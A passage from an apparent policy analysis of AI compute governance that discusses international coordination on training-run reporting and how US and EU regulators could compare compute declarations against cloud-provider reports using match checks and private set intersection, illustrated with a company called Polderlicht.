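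They suggest coordinating more widely through a body like banking's Financial Action Task Force, and perhaps a "club" in which only countries that adopt the oversight rules can buy advanced chips. They warn that the club could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chips. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, advised Commerce to delay requiring the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reminded Commerce of a presidential advisory committee's 2023 warning that even the identity checks could cause friction with allies. Waiting would have reduced the friction and the incentive for customers to move abroad, but waiting for every ally could have delayed the requirement indefinitely.

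The international initiatives of 2026 don't go nearly this far. According to The Next Web, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The United States and Google did not sign. Britain wants its proposed Manchester Compact to cover the disclosure of risks and incidents as well as independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's office. Other governments would learn from an incident alert that something went wrong with a model, but neither initiative appears to commit anyone to exchanging routine records of who trained what. The compact's independent checks would be the natural place to add such an exchange.

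### Comparing figures without showing them

Two governments can check a declaration against a cloud report without exchanging both documents. The table compares three ways of doing so in Polderlicht's case.

| Method | What each side learns | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce sends the full report | The AI Office learns everything in it | Commerce trusts the AI Office to keep it secret |
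| The AI Office sends its figure and Commerce answers "match" or "mismatch" | Commerce learns the declared figure, the AI Office learns only the answer | The AI Office trusts Commerce to compare honestly and keep the figure secret |
| A cryptographic comparison | Both learn whether the figures match | Each trusts the software, and trusts the other to enter its true figure |

Whichever method they use, both sides also depend on the provider having measured correctly.

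The full report is by far the best for an investigation, because the AI Office can see the dates and chip-hours and work out why the figures differ. If the office learns only that the figures don't match, it can't tell whether the cause is a hidden run or a misunderstanding about number formats.

A series of match-or-mismatch answers can also reveal a run's approximate size. Suppose the AI Office knows that a run took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and may ask Commerce about any figure. If each answer halves the possible range on a logarithmic scale, five answers narrow the size to within about 7 percent. To prevent this, Commerce would have to limit the AI Office to one question per declaration. It would also need to answer everyone in the same format, because a reply such as "mismatch, by a lot" discloses part of the report.

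In a cryptographic comparison, two computers exchange scrambled values and calculate an agreed result without either side seeing the other's number. Let *D* be the declared number of operations and let *L* and *U* be the bottom and top of the range calculated from the provider's invoices. Allowing for a 30 percent error in the declaration, the figures match if

$$1.3D \geq L \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7D \leq U$$

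For Polderlicht, *D* is 4.3 × 10^25, *L* is 3.7 × 10^25 and *U* is 6.2 × 10^25, so both conditions hold. If it had declared 9 × 10^24, the first condition would fail, because 1.3 times that number is only about 1.2 × 10^25. In either case the computers would output a single word.

Cryptography can also help with runs that nobody declared, for which the AI Office has no figure to compare. The two offices need to find companies that appear in Commerce's cloud reports but not among the EU's notifications. They can't safely swap lists of company codes that an ordinary formula has scrambled, because the codes are public and a computer could scramble every one and look for matches. A better method gives each office a secret number, *a* for Commerce and *b* for the AI Office:

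1. Both offices use a public formula to turn each company's code into a large number *h*. Commerce raises each of its numbers to the power *a* and sends the results to Brussels.
2. The AI Office raises those results to the power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own companies' numbers, raised to the power *b* and shuffled.
3. Commerce raises the AI Office's numbers to the power *a* and looks for values that appear in both sets.

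The same company produces the same value on both sides, because

$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a$$

The offices use a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out the secret power from the result. Commerce learns which companies in its own reports have made no declaration, and how many companies are on the AI Office's list. The AI Office learns only how many are on Commerce's. Commerce still needs legal permission to tell the AI Office about a company with no declaration, so the method reduces how much the two governments have to share but doesn't remove the need for a sharing agreement. The method also finds only exact matches. If Polderlicht rents through a subsidiary with its own code, Commerce will wrongly conclude that Polderlicht declared nothing, unless both offices use the ultimate parent's code.

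In 2015, researchers in Estonia used related techniques to combine confidential government tax and education records and study whether students who work are less likely to graduate. No party saw another's individual records. A list of large training runs is tiny by comparison, so computing power would not be a problem.

Either side could submit a false list. Commerce could list a company that no provider had reported, to find out whether that company had notified the EU. The AI Office could leave out a European company it wanted to protect. Providers and developers could sign their reports digitally, and the software could accept only signed entries. This would stop an office from inventing entries but not from leaving them out.

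The simplest workable arrangement for the United States and the EU would probably be to tell each other only whether the figures for a declared run match, and to send a full report to a few named officials when they don't. Elaborate cryptography would be more useful between governments that don't trust each other with any figures, such as those of the United States and China, but they would also have the most reason to suspect each other of entering false figures. The OPCW inspects factories for the same reason, rather than relying on declarations alone.
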